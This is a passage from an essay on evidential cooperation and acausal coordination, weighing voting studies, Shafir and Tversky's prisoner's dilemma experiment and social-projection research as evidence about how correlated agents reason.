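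The programs could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens. This might get them out of a bad pattern, but it could also disrupt a good one. Randomizing is less useful for k, because a refusal decided by a coin flip isn't evidence about how agents like k reason, and so doesn't show what k should expect if it refuses deliberately. Also, in ECL nobody sees the result. Talking would help only if the programs interpreted each other's words in the same way, and what a promise implies about someone's behaviour is again a question about what would happen in a hypothetical case.

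How serious this is depends on how strongly other pressures push capable agents towards the same habits of thought, which nobody knows. The problem also grows with the number of parties. Finnveden notes that to find a suitable joint policy, he has to estimate how much influence the others think they have on him and on each other. With three players that makes six numbers, and more if pressing and paying are separate choices.

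### Voting as evidence

Ordinary people also draw conclusions about others from their own choices. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* gives voting as an example. One vote rarely decides an election, but a voter may think, "I'm like the people who share my views in my tendency to vote." So if she votes, many of them probably do too.

In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine that they supported Party A in a country where four million voters supported each of two parties and four million supported neither. Some students read that the unaligned voters would decide the election, and others read that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. A single vote had the same negligible effect in both versions. But those who read that supporters' turnout would be decisive were more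 willing to vote, and they saw their own vote as a better sign of whether their party would win.

This makes sense only if the students thought their voting was better evidence about Party A's supporters than about Party B's. Equally good evidence about both would favour neither side. So they seem to have assumed, as DiGiovanni does, that their choices were more correlated with those of people who wanted the same outcome.

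That doesn't make them right to vote for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an agent can probably use only a small part of its total influence on others. Someone who votes out of habit may be quite similar to millions of other habitual voters. But if she votes *because* of correlations with other voters, her vote is mainly evidence about the few people who reason the same way.

### Cooperation when the other's choice is unknown

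Eldar Shafir and Tversky looked at the prisoner's dilemma more directly in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton students played a series of games on a computer, supposedly against a different person each time. The series included prisoner's dilemmas in which two cooperators got 75 points each, two defectors got 30 each, and a lone defector got 85 while the other player got 25. Students played each dilemma three times, once without being told the other player's choice, once after being told that the other had cooperated, and once after being told that the other had defected.

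| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The other player defected** | 3% |
| **The other player cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the other's choice** | 37% |

In about a quarter of the sets of three, a student defected whichever choice they knew the other player had made, but cooperated when that choice was hidden. This is odd if students were just choosing the best response, since defecting was better either way and they had shown they knew it.

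This pattern makes sense under EDT. Once a player knows what the other did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so she should defect. If she doesn't know, she should cooperate as long as she thinks the two choices are more than about 57 percent likely to match. But the figures don't show that the students reasoned this way. Shafir and Tversky doubted that the students really believed they could affect the other player, and described them as acting as if they did. The students might also have thought more about what was good for both players when they didn't know the other's choice.

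Every player in these games wanted the other to cooperate. Nobody was in k's position, so the results are weak evidence about whether people would help a group whose cooperation hurts them.

### Projecting one's choice onto others

Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to be like oneself *social projection*. Joachim Krueger and his colleagues have argued that it can explain cooperation in social dilemmas. An undecided person expects more cooperation from others when she imagines cooperating than when she imagines defecting, so cooperating looks better to her.

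Robyn Dawes showed in 1989 that some projection is reasonable. Suppose you think every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Your own choice is then a sample of one. If you cooperate, the chance that the next person does is two thirds, and if you defect, it is one third. The perceived influence is the difference between these chances, one third. With the payoffs in Shafir and Tversky's game, cooperating would be worth about 58 points and defecting about 48.

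Krueger's critics object to using this as a reason to cooperate. People who cooperate do expect more cooperation from others, but they may have chosen first and then predicted others' choices from their own, or they may have cooperated because they already expected others to. In either case, the expectation didn't change with the choice in the way the argument requires. The older worry about EDT also applies. If I cooperate *in order to* get a more encouraging sample, it is less clear that the sample is evidence about people who had other reasons.

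Even if we set these objections aside, the influence shrinks quickly as we learn about other people. If you have seen how 97 others chose, your own choice is one more observation and moves your estimate for the next person by only one percentage point. It counts as an observation only if you and the next person belong to the same population. A 2005 review by Robbins and Krueger found that people project much more strongly onto groups they belong to than onto other groups.

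Suppose i treats itself and j as two draws from one unknown population, and k as a draw from an unrelated one. Then i's influence on j is one third, which would leave i indifferent about pressing for j's sake, and a slightly less even starting opinion could make it favor either choice. Its influence on k is zero. To justify paying k, i would have to treat all three as draws from the same population, but k obviously differs from the other two in that it loses when they cooperate.
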